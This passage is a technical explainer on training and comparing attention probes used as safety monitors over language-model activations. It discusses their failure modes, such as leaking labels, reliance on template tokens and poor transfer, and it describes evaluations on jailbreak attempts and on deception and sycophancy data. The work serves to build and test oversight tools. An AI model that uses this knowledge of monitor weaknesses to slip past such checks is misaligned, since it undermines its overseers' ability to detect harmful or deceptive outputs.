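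For each token, the method computes a linear score from the activations of all layers joined together. It then averages each score with those of the 15 tokens before it, which gives a smoothed score z_t. Each z_t has its own cross-entropy loss, ℓ(y, z_t), where y is the label of the whole exchange. The training loss is a weighted sum of these losses:

w_16·ℓ(y, z_16) + … + w_n·ℓ(y, z_n)

The weights w_t are a softmax of z_t/φ, with φ = 1. The sum starts at token 16, the first with a full window. A softmax probe, by contrast, combines the token scores first and computes one loss from the result:

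ℓ(y, w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n)

The softmax probe's loss and the weighted sum of losses differ even when the scores and weights are the same. If the four value scores −1, 4, −1 and −1 came from a real emergency, then at φ = 5 and without smoothing, the softmax probe's loss would be 0.23 and the weighted sum of losses 0.70. The weighted sum is never smaller, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the score. Here it is larger because the three words at −1 each count as a wrong prediction, whereas the softmax probe's loss depends only on the combined score, which is on the correct side.

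The larger difference is that a softmax probe still needs its softmax weights to score a text after training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues train an ordinary linear probe and use the softmax only during training. When their probe is in use, an exponential moving average smooths its token scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Softmax weighting reduces a problem that arises when one label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one goes on to something harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe's output on the shared passage towards "harmful" in one exchange and towards "harmless" in the other. The best compromise would be a probability of 0.5, although the passage is harmless in both. Softmax weighting almost removes this conflict when the probe scores tokens in the passage at −5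 and tokens in the harmful part at +5, because each passage token then has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a token in the harmful part.

The softmax weights depend on the signed score, not its absolute value. Weighting by absolute value would put heavy weight on confident "harmless" predictions and so penalise the probe for correctly judging the opening passage harmless. In a harmless exchange, the softmax gives most of the weight to the position that looks most dangerous. This suits a monitor that stops the reply at the first alarm, because one false alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

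Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, with each probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than a loss based on the highest probability so far. They note that such a loss sends a training signal only through the highest-scoring position, which can make the probe hard to train. The 2018 comparison of sound-recognition rules describes the same problem with max pooling, where the model may not learn from other occurrences of a sound in the recording. Cunningham and colleagues' experiments compared losses for a linear probe, so they do not show whether weighting the loss works better than learning an attention probe's query.

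He and colleagues argue that softmax weighting makes probes rely on a few high-scoring tokens, such as the name of a pathogen in a harmless biology question. They keep the 16-token smoothing but replace the weighted losses with a single loss on the average of the eight highest smoothed scores. They want several parts of the text to support an alarm, but neighbouring windows overlap in 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 smoothed scores and can fill all eight places. They also add a penalty for large differences among the smoothed scores, with the most weight on the high ones. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, because the evidence in harmful ones can come in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

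## How is an attention probe trained?

Most attention probes train on a simpler loss than Anthropic's weighted sum, with one cross-entropy term for each text. Write f for the weighted sum of value scores, a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n, so that p = σ(f + b). In one formula, the loss for a text with label y is

L = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

and the optimiser lowers the average of L over the training texts. Kramár and colleagues use this loss for the probes they train.

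### The two gradients

The gradient of f with respect to a vector lists how fast f changes as each entry of that vector changes. Changing v leaves the weights alone, so the gradient for v is the weighted average activation:

∇_v f = a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n

The query vector q affects f only through the weights. Raising token k's query score raises its own weight at a rate of a_k·(1 − a_k) and lowers the weight of every other token j at a rate of a_j·a_k. Adding up the effects on f gives

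∂f/∂s_k = a_k·u_k − a_k·(a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n) = a_k·(u_k − f)

Since s_k = q·x_k, the gradient for q is

∇_q f = a_1·(u_1 − f)·x_1 + … + a_n·(u_n − f)·x_n

The derivative of the loss with respect to f is p − y, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η·(y − p)·∇_v f to v and η·(y − p)·∇_q f to q. On a positive text, q moves towards the activations of tokens whose value scores are above the text's current score, and away from those below it. On a negative text, it moves the opposite way. In both cases, attention shifts towards tokens that bring p closer to y, and the step shrinks as p approaches y.

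Suppose the training set has two texts, "Grandpa collapsed laughing again" (negative) and "Grandpa collapsed again" (positive). Training starts with q = 0 and b = 0, and "collapsed" has a value score of 4 while every other word has −1. The table gives the number that multiplies each word's activation in the update to q, before scaling by the learning rate.

| Token | From the negative text | From the positive text | Sum |
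|---|---|---|---|
| Grandpa | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| collapsed | −0.53 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| laughing | 0.18 | (absent) | 0.18 |
| again | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.01 |

The negative text alone pushes q towards "laughing" no more than towards "Grandpa" or "again", because all three words have the same value score. The positive text cancels nearly all of the push towards "Grandpa", whose activation is identical in both texts because nothing comes before it. It does the same for "again" if that word's two activations are similar. q therefore turns towards "laughing". In practice, the activations of different words overlap, so a step towards one word also raises the query scores of words with similar activations.

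### Why the starting point matters

Training q and v together is not a convex problem. For example, if a positive text has two tokens whose activations are the single numbers 1 and −1, the score is f = v·tanh(q). Setting q and v both to 1 gives a score of 0.76 and a loss of 0.38, and so does setting both to −1. Halfway between them, at q = v = 0, the loss is 0.69. In a convex problem, the loss there could not exceed the average of the losses at the two ends.

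The two solutions fit the training text equally well but give different outputs on other texts. On a new text with activations 1 and 0, the first solution gives 0.73 and the second gives −0.27. The random seed can determine which solution training reaches.

At q = v = 0 in this example, both gradients are zero and training cannot start. In general, q gets no gradient from a text whose value scores are all equal, since every u_j − f is then zero. Starting v at zero makes the scores equal, but in a real dataset this usually only delays training, because v still has a gradient and q can start to move once v has. Starting several heads with the same q and the same v causes a permanent problem. Their gradients are the same at every step, so eight such heads would stay identical and could represent no more than one head can.

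EleutherAI starts q at zero and v at random values. The blog post doesn't explain why, but both choices make sense given the gradients. A random v makes the value scores unequal and the heads different. With q at zero, the probe starts as a mean probe. A large random q could instead put nearly all the initial weight on a few arbitrary tokens. The other tokens would then have very little influence on training, because every term in both gradients contains a_j.

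### Four published recipes

The four recipes below all use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. An epoch is one pass through the training texts.

| Recipe | Length of training | Learning rate | Texts per step | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 500 steps | Not stated | Not stated | Three layers in each of two small Gemma models |
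| McKenzie and colleagues | Up to 200 epochs | 0.005, falling to 0.0005 | 64 (four batches of 16) | 31 of 80 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | 200 steps | 0.005 | All | 12, 19 or 20 of 32, depending on the behaviour |
| Kramár and colleagues | 1,000 steps | 0.0001 | All | Halfway through the model |

The models, data and probes all differ, so the table cannot show which settings are best. Kramár and colleagues, for example, train a two-layer network of width 100 together with the query and value vectors. Their learning rate is a fiftieth of the one McKenzie and colleagues start with. McKenzie and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each type of probe and warn that a more thorough search might change how the methods rank.

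EleutherAI chooses the weight decay separately for each dataset. It sets aside 20% of the texts for testing and divides the rest into five parts. For each of four values (0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1), it trains five times, each time holding out a different part to check the result. This takes 20 training runs before the final one.

The other two known weight decay values are 0.001 in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and 0.003 in the study by Kramár and colleagues. Both are probably too small to matter. Standard software multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so 0.001 would shrink the parameters by only about 0.1% over 200 steps, and 0.003 by about 0.03% over 1,000. Any protection against overfitting has to come from other methods, such as stopping a run after 50 epochs without improvement, as McKenzie and colleagues do. Kramár and colleagues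 saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data, even though each run passes over the same 3,175 texts 1,000 times. They used short texts because training on very long ones takes far more computing resources.

Researchers usually choose the layer by experimenting with a simpler probe. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 in an early round of five-fold cross-validation and kept it, although a later plot for mean probes peaks at layer 30. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests each layer with a probe whose direction is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, so it needs no optimiser. Choosing the layer this way slightly favours that probe over the others, according to the study. An attention probe might do better at another layer, since it can use information in a few tokens that averaging over all tokens would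 dilute.

The depth of a good layer in one model is also a poor predictor of its depth in another. Both studies trained probes on the same set of high-stakes conversations. The selected layer was 39% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B in one study and 62.5% of the way through the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in the other, though the two studies used different measures to select it.

### Which tokens enter the softmax

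Software processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones to the same length. If the padding positions have activations of zero, their query and value scores are also zero. Since e^0 = 1, each padding position still gets as much weight as a real token with a query score of zero.

The four-token sentence scored −0.52. Padding it to 12 positions without excluding the padding from the softmax changes the score to −0.29, and padding it to 100 changes it to −0.05. The score then depends on the length of the longest text in the batch. Setting the padding weights to zero after the softmax does not help, because the remaining weights no longer add up to one.

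Setting the query score of every padding position to minus infinity before the softmax fixes this, because it makes the weights of those positions exactly zero and leaves the other weights correct. The ngc-learn software library does this in *Source code for ngclearn.utils.analysis.attentive_probe*. EleutherAI's example code passes the probe a mask, a list that marks which positions hold real tokens.

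The same mask can exclude chat template tokens, the fixed markers and headers that software adds around each message. These made up 53% of a text's tokens in the high-stakes training data, so if they were kept, more than half of the weight would go to them at the start of training, when q = 0. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* removed them because they were the same in both classes and diluted the signal, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had kept them.

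An attention probe can learn to ignore template tokens, but it can also learn to rely on them. A marker at the start of the prompt has the same activation in every text, so its query score and value score are constants. If its query score is fairly high, it pulls the result towards a default answer whenever no other token has a higher query score. That default may stop working if the developer changes the template. The study does not report how much attention weight template tokens received, so this risk is inferred from the formula. Removing the template can also discard useful information, because the activation of a marker after the user's message can reflect the whole message.

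A mask must also exclude words that reveal the label. In the same study's training data for deception, a system prompt tells the model to be either honest or deceptive, and the reply that follows is the same in both cases. The mask therefore keeps only the reply, which in one example is 7 of 56 tokens. Without the mask, a mean probe would give the word "deceptive" a small share of the weight, but an attention probe could give it almost all the weight and score very well in training by detecting the instruction.

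### Activations that are too large

Larger activations concentrate the attention weights, just as a longer q does. If every activation in the four-token sentence were ten times as large, "laughing" would have about 485 million times the weight of each of the other words.

If the probe puts almost all its attention on the wrong token, training can hardly correct it, because the gradient for q is almost zero. This gradient multiplies each token's activation by a_j·(u_j − f). For the ignored tokens, the attention weight a_j is almost zero. For the dominant token, the probe's output f almost equals the token's value u_j, so the difference is almost zero.

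AdamW makes this more likely. Its first step changes every entry of q by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.005 and an activation of 8,192 entries of size 1, that step could change a token's query score by up to 41, though positive and negative contributions usually cancel much of the change. Activations ten times as large would raise the limit to 410, and a learning rate of 0.0001 would lower it from 41 to 0.8.

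Dividing the query scores by √d, as Zeng and colleagues do, reduces the problem. Another remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each entry's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts all the entries on a similar scale for the optimiser. It doesn't change which attention probes are possible, because q, v and b can absorb both operations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* lists standardised inputs for its last-token and mean probes, but not for its attention probe.

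ngc-learn offers layer normalisation of the inputs, which rescales each token's activation separately. Unlike standardising, this does change what the probe can learn, since it removes differences in overall size between tokens. McKenzie and colleagues take their activations from before the language model's own layer normalisation, so their probe works with those differences still in place.

### How much the seed matters

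Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes of each architecture, differing only in their seeds, and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The table compares that probe with the median seed and with the seed that did best on the test data. All figures are "test loss", the paper's term for a weighted mix of false positive and false negative rates on the test data. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest value score from each head.

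| Architecture | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention probe | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

Across all ten architectures, choosing the seed on validation data lowered the error by 0.008 on average. The median improvement was 0.003. The average is higher because two architectures that take maxima, one of them MultiMax, account for about 70% of the total improvement. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median one. Changing the architecture from the mean probe to attention within windows lowered the median error by 0.037, about 12 times the median improvement from choosing a seed.

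The mean probe hardly varies with the seed, as expected for a convex problem. The attention probe varies a good deal, and its best seed had about half the error of the one that Kramár and colleagues would have deployed. Part of that gap is luck, because the best seed was picked from 100 results on the test data. The test data also contained very long texts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), which the validation data lacked. Probes that score equally well on validation data can therefore differ on the texts that matter most, and the paper suggests that a better mix of validation data might help identify the better probes.

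On public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, the best seed beat the median by 0.007 in AUROC for the attention probe and by 0.014 for the linear probe. The linear probe varied more even though its training problem is convex. Its training was probably incomplete, because Kramár and colleagues had tuned the settings for larger probes. This tuning also affects comparisons between architectures.

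Averaging several probes avoids having to choose one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains three attention probes with different seeds and averages their scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so on every text the loss of the averaged score is at most the average of the three probes' losses. The average can still do worse than the best of the three, but averaging needs no validation data. Averaging the scores of three single-head probes before the sigmoid is the same as using one probe with three heads, each with its value vector divided by three.

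## Does an attention probe classify better than simpler pooling?

On texts of ordinary length, attention probes beat last-token probes on many tasks but have little or no advantage over mean probes. The largest overall gain among the comparisons below is 0.17 in median AUROC, but that comparison used an attention probe with an extra neural network inside it and a poorly tuned linear probe. The gains are much smaller when the two probes differ in little except their pooling.

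### High-stakes conversations

In one of the fairest comparisons, McKenzie and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on activations from the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using the same training texts and optimiser.

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. One pair of messages consists of a high-stakes request for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail and a low-stakes question about what to put in a park. The messages are about 20 to 200 words long, are written in English, French, German or Hindi, and vary in tone and style.

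GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words. The researchers therefore removed texts whose labels a simple classifier could predict just from which words they contained. They also dropped texts that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, or rated without much confidence. The remaining texts are clear cases in which a single word seldom determines the label. This probably helps mean and attention pooling more than it helps max pooling.

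The evaluation texts came from six outside datasets and were labelled by GPT-4o. The researchers balanced each dataset so that half of its texts were high-stakes.

| Dataset | Content | Development texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 278 | 604 |
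| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 274 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Texts about mental health | None | 540 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | None | 1,513 |

On the development texts, the attention probe had the highest average AUROC, above 0.95. On the test texts it averaged 0.916, slightly below the softmax probe. The mean probe was close behind both, while the last-token probe did badly throughout. The max probe and the max of rolling means scored close to the best probes on MTS Dialog, where McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the label depends on specific words.

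The Mental Health texts may help explain why the softmax probe overtook the attention probe. They had no development split, so they were not used when the attention probe was chosen as the best. On these texts, the softmax probe beat a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter language model, but the attention probe did not.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. The error bars come from three training runs with different seeds, so they leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test texts. For the 86 test texts of MTS Dialog, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.05 at an AUROC of 0.95. The differences between probes are more certain than the scores themselves because all the probes score the same texts, but a gap of 0.01 on a test set this small still means little. The training settings also differed somewhat. Training stopped after 50 epochs without improvement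 for the attention probe and after 10 for the softmax probe.

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and that only the attention, softmax and mean probes take every token into account. But the last token's activation can also draw on every token, which leaves open why a probe cannot make better use of it. A later study suggests part of the answer.

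### The same task in a smaller model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used a subsample of the same training texts with Llama-3.1-8B. It also covered deception and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. For each behaviour, the study fitted a logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier) on the last token's activations, another on the mean-pooled activations, and an attention probe with one head. The table gives their AUROC. "Held-out" texts are of the same kind as the training texts, and the other sets come from other sources or cover a new subject.

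| Test set | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High-stakes, held-out | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| High-stakes, Anthropic HH-RLHF | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, held-out | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

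On held-out high-stakes texts, the last-token probe scores 0.968, so the final activation carries most of the relevant information. On real conversations, its score drops to 0.686, and it trails the attention probe by 0.069 rather than 0.028. The last-token probe's weakness in this task is therefore largely that what it learns transfers poorly to other kinds of text.

Across the four sets that were not held-out texts, the mean probe averages 0.820, the attention probe 0.816 and the last-token probe 0.726. The attention probe does at least as well as the mean probe on all five sets that keep the format of the training texts. One of these is AI Liar, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions before them differ. The mean probe does better on Roleplaying and Anthropic HH-RLHF, whose format differs most from the training texts. Kramár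 and colleagues similarly judge that attention probes may be the best choice when deployment does not bring a large distribution shift.

This pattern may instead come from how the probes were trained. The study fitted the last-token and mean probes with L-BFGS, an optimiser suited to convex problems, and a strong penalty on large parameters. It trained the attention probe with AdamW and a weight decay too small to matter. A strong penalty often lowers accuracy slightly on familiar texts and raises it somewhat on unfamiliar ones, and the mean probe differs from the attention probe in the same way here. McKenzie and colleagues, who used AdamW for both, found no such deficit for attention on their outside datasets.

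The 95% intervals are also wide. On Roleplaying, they run from 0.67 to 0.74 for the mean probe and from 0.62 to 0.69 for the attention probe. AI Liar has only 54 examples.

The study's scores on Anthropic HH-RLHF are surprisingly low. Its attention probe scores 0.755, against about 0.96 for the probe of McKenzie and colleagues, and the study suggests that their larger model accounts for the difference. But McKenzie and colleagues also trained an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and it averaged 0.887 over the six datasets, only 0.029 below the 70B model. Even if the two models had scored the same on the other five datasets, the 8B model's score on Anthropic HH-RLHF would still be about 0.79. Some of the gap probably comes from other differences, such as the smaller training set or the removal of template tokens. The study's ranking of the pooling rules on this dataset may therefore depend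 on its setup.

A small difference in AUROC can also hide a useful difference between probes. On held-out high-stakes texts, the attention probe's AUROC is 0.003 higher than the mean probe's. At a 1% false positive rate, the attention probe detects 94% of the high-stakes texts, while the mean probe detects 86% and the last-token probe 68%. That advantage almost disappears on Anthropic HH-RLHF, where the attention probe detects 7%, the mean probe 5% and the last-token probe 6%.

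### What the optimiser contributes

EleutherAI compared the pooling rules on many more tasks, using activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Eleven of the datasets come from an earlier project called MOSAIC and include bank customers' questions, product reviews, news stories and computer code. A second group comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of what individual neurons represent. EleutherAI measured accuracy, so these results cannot be compared with the AUROC figures above.

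Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the MOSAIC datasets but generally did worse on the Haystack datasets, and neither fixed pooling rule was better overall.

Attention probes with eight heads beat mean probes on most of the MOSAIC datasets, while results with a single head were mixed. On the Haystack datasets, even one head beat the mean probe, but eight heads were not clearly better than a last-token probe, and the results were noisy. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the better of mean and last-token pooling on a given dataset. They are still useful when you don't know in advance which of the two will work better.

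EleutherAI also used different optimisers, training the attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW and the fixed-rule probes for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS. As a check, it trained mean probes with AdamW, and they did worse than the L-BFGS versions. Eight-head attention probes beat the AdamW mean probes every time, but beat the L-BFGS ones only most of the time. Training every probe with AdamW would therefore have exaggerated attention's advantage, because the mean probes would have been undertrained.

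The mismatch could also work against attention, because if AdamW fails to find the best mean probe, it may also fail to find the best attention probe. The blog post presents the results as scatter plots without average gains or error bars, so it gives evidence about which probe classifies better but not by how much.

EleutherAI's results were still mixed when it compared single-head attention probes with mean probes and trained both with AdamW. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of learned weighting, but the attention probes also have a learned position bias, which the mean probes lack.

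### Sixty datasets against the last token

Comparing an attention probe with a probe that uses only the last token can make attention look better than it is, because the attention probe both uses every token and learns how to weight them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes this comparison on 60 datasets, with activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The texts in its full collection range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

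As described earlier, adding an attention probe more than halved the share of datasets on which probes on sparse features won. The report that first claimed an advantage for sparse features took the maximum of each entry over all tokens for both kinds of probe. This suits sparse features, because each is meant to represent something specific. The individual entries of an ordinary activation usually have no such meaning, so their separate maxima summarize the text poorly. The attention probe was a better way to combine ordinary activations across the whole text.

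That result doesn't show that attention is better than the last token in general, because the researchers used validation data to choose between the two for each dataset. In a direct comparison, the last-token probe had the higher AUROC on at least 20 of the 60 datasets. It scored above 0.99 on more than a quarter of the datasets, which leaves hardly any room for improvement.

| Task | Last token | Attention | Difference |
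|---|---|---|---|
| Is this New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.872 | +0.092 |
| Is this text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.812 | +0.090 |
| Is this physics answer true? | 0.885 | 0.903 | +0.018 |
| Was this text written by an AI? | 0.975 | 0.979 | +0.004 |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.867 | −0.024 |

The place names suggest why attention can help. In "Inwood Basketball Courts", the first word identifies the neighbourhood, while the last token is part of "Courts", which could describe a place in any borough. A query vector can learn to give more weight to the informative word wherever it appears. Comparing two sentences is different because the language model has to relate one to the other, and only the final activation can draw on both in full.

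A method can use every token and still classify poorly. The study also tried reducing each token's activations to the 20 directions in which activations vary most, then joining the results into one long vector. On the physics answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.541, barely better than guessing.

In the AI-writing dataset, AI-written texts more often end in a full stop and human texts more often end in a space. A last-token probe can therefore do well partly by detecting punctuation, and an attention probe can learn to do the same. The small difference in their performance is weak evidence of how well either would recognise AI writing elsewhere.

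### An extra neural network inside the probe

Kramár and colleagues reused some of these datasets to check whether their probes worked outside cybersecurity. They also used Gemma-2-9B and trained each architecture with 100 seeds per dataset. Their attention probe has ten heads and first transforms each token's activation with a small neural network.

In their table of results, the median AUROC across nine datasets is 0.983 for the attention probe and 0.951 for logistic regression. In the accompanying text, which refers to 12 datasets, the medians are 0.975 and 0.944. The attention probe's advantage is about 0.03 in both cases.

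Most of this advantage comes from a few of the nine datasets. On commonsense morality, where the task is to classify whether an action is wrong, the attention probe leads by 0.11. On the other eight, the gap ranges from 0 to 0.04 and averages about 0.02.

Kramár and colleagues took the scores for this logistic regression from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where the standard probe uses only the last token. The comparison therefore simultaneously changes which tokens the probe uses, how it weights them, how many heads it has and whether it can respond to non-linear combinations within an activation.

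Kramár and colleagues also trained their own linear probe, which averages over the tokens. Its median AUROC was 0.815, which makes attention's advantage look five times as large (0.17) as it does against the borrowed logistic regression. They attribute this low score to the tuning described earlier and treat the logistic regression as the proper reference.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports results on three of the datasets, and its attention probe has one head and no extra network. Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of what each change contributes.

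| Probe | Commonsense morality | Entertainment news | Politics news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | 0.833 | 0.951 | 0.978 |
| Mean, linear, poorly tuned | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Attention, one head, no network | 0.860 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Attention, ten heads, with network | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On commonsense morality, replacing the last token with plain attention adds 0.027. The larger probe adds another 0.08, which Kramár and colleagues think may be due to the network. For entertainment news, the mean probe does about as well as plain attention despite its poor tuning, so the gain over the last token seems to come from using the whole text. For politics news, plain attention does slightly worse than the last token. The studies trained their probes differently and each column covers a single dataset, so only the large differences deserve much trust.

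### Which tasks suit which rule

The sycophancy data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suits last-token pooling because the deciding evidence comes at the end. A professor claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the assistant believes. The assistant replies "I think 18 − 12 =" followed by a number, and only that number separates a sycophantic reply from an honest one. Mean pooling averages it with the tokens that both replies share, and it came last of the three rules on both sycophancy sets. The attention probe learned to give the answer more weight, and in one example it gave 38% of the weight to the token that repeated the professor's claim.

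An even simpler probe did best on the arithmetic set, with an AUROC of 0.879 compared with 0.861 for the attention probe. Its direction is the average last-token activation of the sycophantic replies minus that of the honest ones, so computing it requires no optimiser.

Mean pooling suits the high-stakes data because the evidence is spread across the text. The probed part of a high-stakes training text has a median length of 58 tokens, compared with six for deception. The small margins in both high-stakes studies suggest that an average is hard to improve on when that many tokens contribute.

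Learned weights should help most when the evidence is in a few words whose position varies. The place names fit this description, and hate speech probably does too, since a single slur can determine the label.

An attention probe is a reasonable default when the type of task is unknown. On the four deception, high-stakes and sycophancy sets that were not held-out texts, it always ranked second or third among the study's five probes, which included two built from differences of averages. Each of the other probes ranked fourth or last at least once. Testing the mean and the last token on validation data would be an alternative that takes little compute, provided that the validation texts resemble those the probe will be used on.

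### What the learned weights add

An experiment to measure the value of learned weights should change only the pooling rule. For attention against mean pooling, the high-stakes comparison by McKenzie and colleagues comes closest. Both probes are linear and share an optimiser, a layer and a training set, and the researchers describe attention's improvement over the mean as small. Their softmax probe has no separate query vector, so comparing it with the attention probe helps to isolate what that vector adds. The attention probe did better than the softmax probe on the development texts but slightly worse on the test texts, so the separate query vector brought no reliable gain there.

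Kramár and colleagues ran a similar test of the maximum. Their MultiMax probe uses the same kind of network as their attention probe, and one version has the same ten heads. Its median AUROC on the public datasets was 0.979, against 0.983 for attention. Taking attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeping the highest also gave 0.979. Changing how the probe combines the tokens therefore changed the median AUROC by about 0.004, roughly an eighth of attention's advantage over the borrowed logistic regression.

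The rest of that advantage must come from some mixture of the network, the extra heads, the use of all tokens and the training. Testing a mean probe with the same network would help separate these effects. Kramár and colleagues define such a probe but do not report results for it on the public datasets.

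## When do the extra parameters help, and when do they overfit?

A probe can gain capacity over a mean probe through a separate query vector, more heads, or a non-linear layer such as the network Kramár and colleagues place in front of their heads. For activations of 8,192 entries, the three together can raise the parameter count from about 8,000 to about 831,000. Labelled texts are much scarcer than parameters at that size, since McKenzie and colleagues trained on 8,000 texts and Kramár and colleagues on 3,175.

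A probe overfits when it learns details of its training texts that do not hold elsewhere. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of texts is a poor way to predict this, because even a mean probe often has more parameters than texts. A linear probe can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 texts, provided their average activations are affinely independent. A mean probe on Llama-3.3-70B could therefore classify all 8,000 training texts correctly even if the labels were random. Extra parameters then cannot raise the best possible training accuracy, but they change which of the many perfect fits the optimiser finds, and some of those fits work better on new texts than others.

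### How many labelled texts a query vector needs

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on different amounts of data and measured average AUROC on the outside datasets. The mean probe was strongest on small training sets. The attention and softmax probes did best once the training set passed a certain size, which was below the full 8,000 texts. That size probably depends on the task, so it would be a mistake to assume it applies to another dataset.

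The softmax probe has the same number of parameters as the mean probe because the researcher sets its temperature in advance. It still needed more data than the mean probe, so parameter count alone cannot explain the difference.

For a mean probe, the gradient from each training text moves v along a single direction, the text's average activation. With plain gradient descent from v = 0, v therefore stays a combination of those averages. With a hundred training texts, v can move in at most 100 independent directions, however large d is.

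In an attention probe, the gradient from each text moves v along that text's weighted average activation, which changes whenever the attention weights change. The direction in which it moves q also changes during training. Over many steps, both vectors can become combinations of individual token activations. A hundred texts of 58 tokens each have 5,800 token activations but only 100 labels, so there are many more ways to fit those labels by accident. The same applies to the softmax probe, whose weights change with v. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient, so these counts are only a rough guide to the probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained.

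A small number of labels can still help if the probe has already been trained on other data. McKenzie and colleagues trained attention and softmax probes on the 8,000 synthetic texts, then for 20 more epochs on texts from the datasets they wanted to monitor. As few as 32 such texts, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more texts, the probes did better than prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge the stakes.

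When there were few new texts, probes trained only on them did much worse. Training on the synthetic data first still helped with 256 new texts. A set of 32 texts fits into one batch, so 20 epochs are only 20 updates, compared with up to 25,000 in the original training. That probably keeps the probe close to its starting point and limits overfitting.

Mixing the new texts into the synthetic training set worked slightly less well than this second round of training. McKenzie and colleagues repeated each new text five times in the mixture, but 32 texts still make up only 2% of it. The gains were measured on the same datasets that supplied the new texts, so they show that a probe can adapt to a known source with little new data, but not that it improves on unseen sources.

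### More heads and higher attention entropy

EleutherAI trained probes with one, two and eight heads. Most datasets benefited from both increases, and going from one head to two had about the same effect on accuracy as going from two to eight. Each of the last six heads therefore contributed, on average, about a sixth as much as the second.

EleutherAI also measured how widely the heads spread their attention, using the entropy of the attention weights:

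H = −(a_1·ln a_1 + … + a_n·ln a_n)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have equal weight. Since that maximum grows with the length of the text, EleutherAI compared each entropy with the maximum for a text of the same length. In "Grandpa collapsed laughing again", where "laughing" has 71% of the weight, the entropy is 0.92 and the maximum is 1.39, a ratio of 0.66. Doubling q gives "laughing" 95% of the weight and lowers the ratio to 0.19.

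The ratio generally rose with the number of heads, though it varied a good deal between datasets. So probes with more heads were usually more accurate, while their average head was less selective. EleutherAI does not explain the rise, but it may come from the training method. Every query starts at zero, which gives a ratio of 1. With eight heads, the total score can fit the labels with a smaller change to each query, so each head may stay closer to mean pooling.

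Alternatively, a few heads may focus sharply while the others remain nearly uniform. The published ratios are averages over all heads and texts, so they cannot distinguish between these cases. A high ratio alone is therefore no reason to remove heads. A researcher can test a head directly by replacing its weights with equal weights and measuring how much accuracy falls.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* ran this check on image models and found that replacing a head's weights reduced accuracy more when the head had low entropy. This is consistent with EleutherAI's result, which compares probes with different numbers of heads rather than heads within a probe.

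### What image models show about accuracy per parameter

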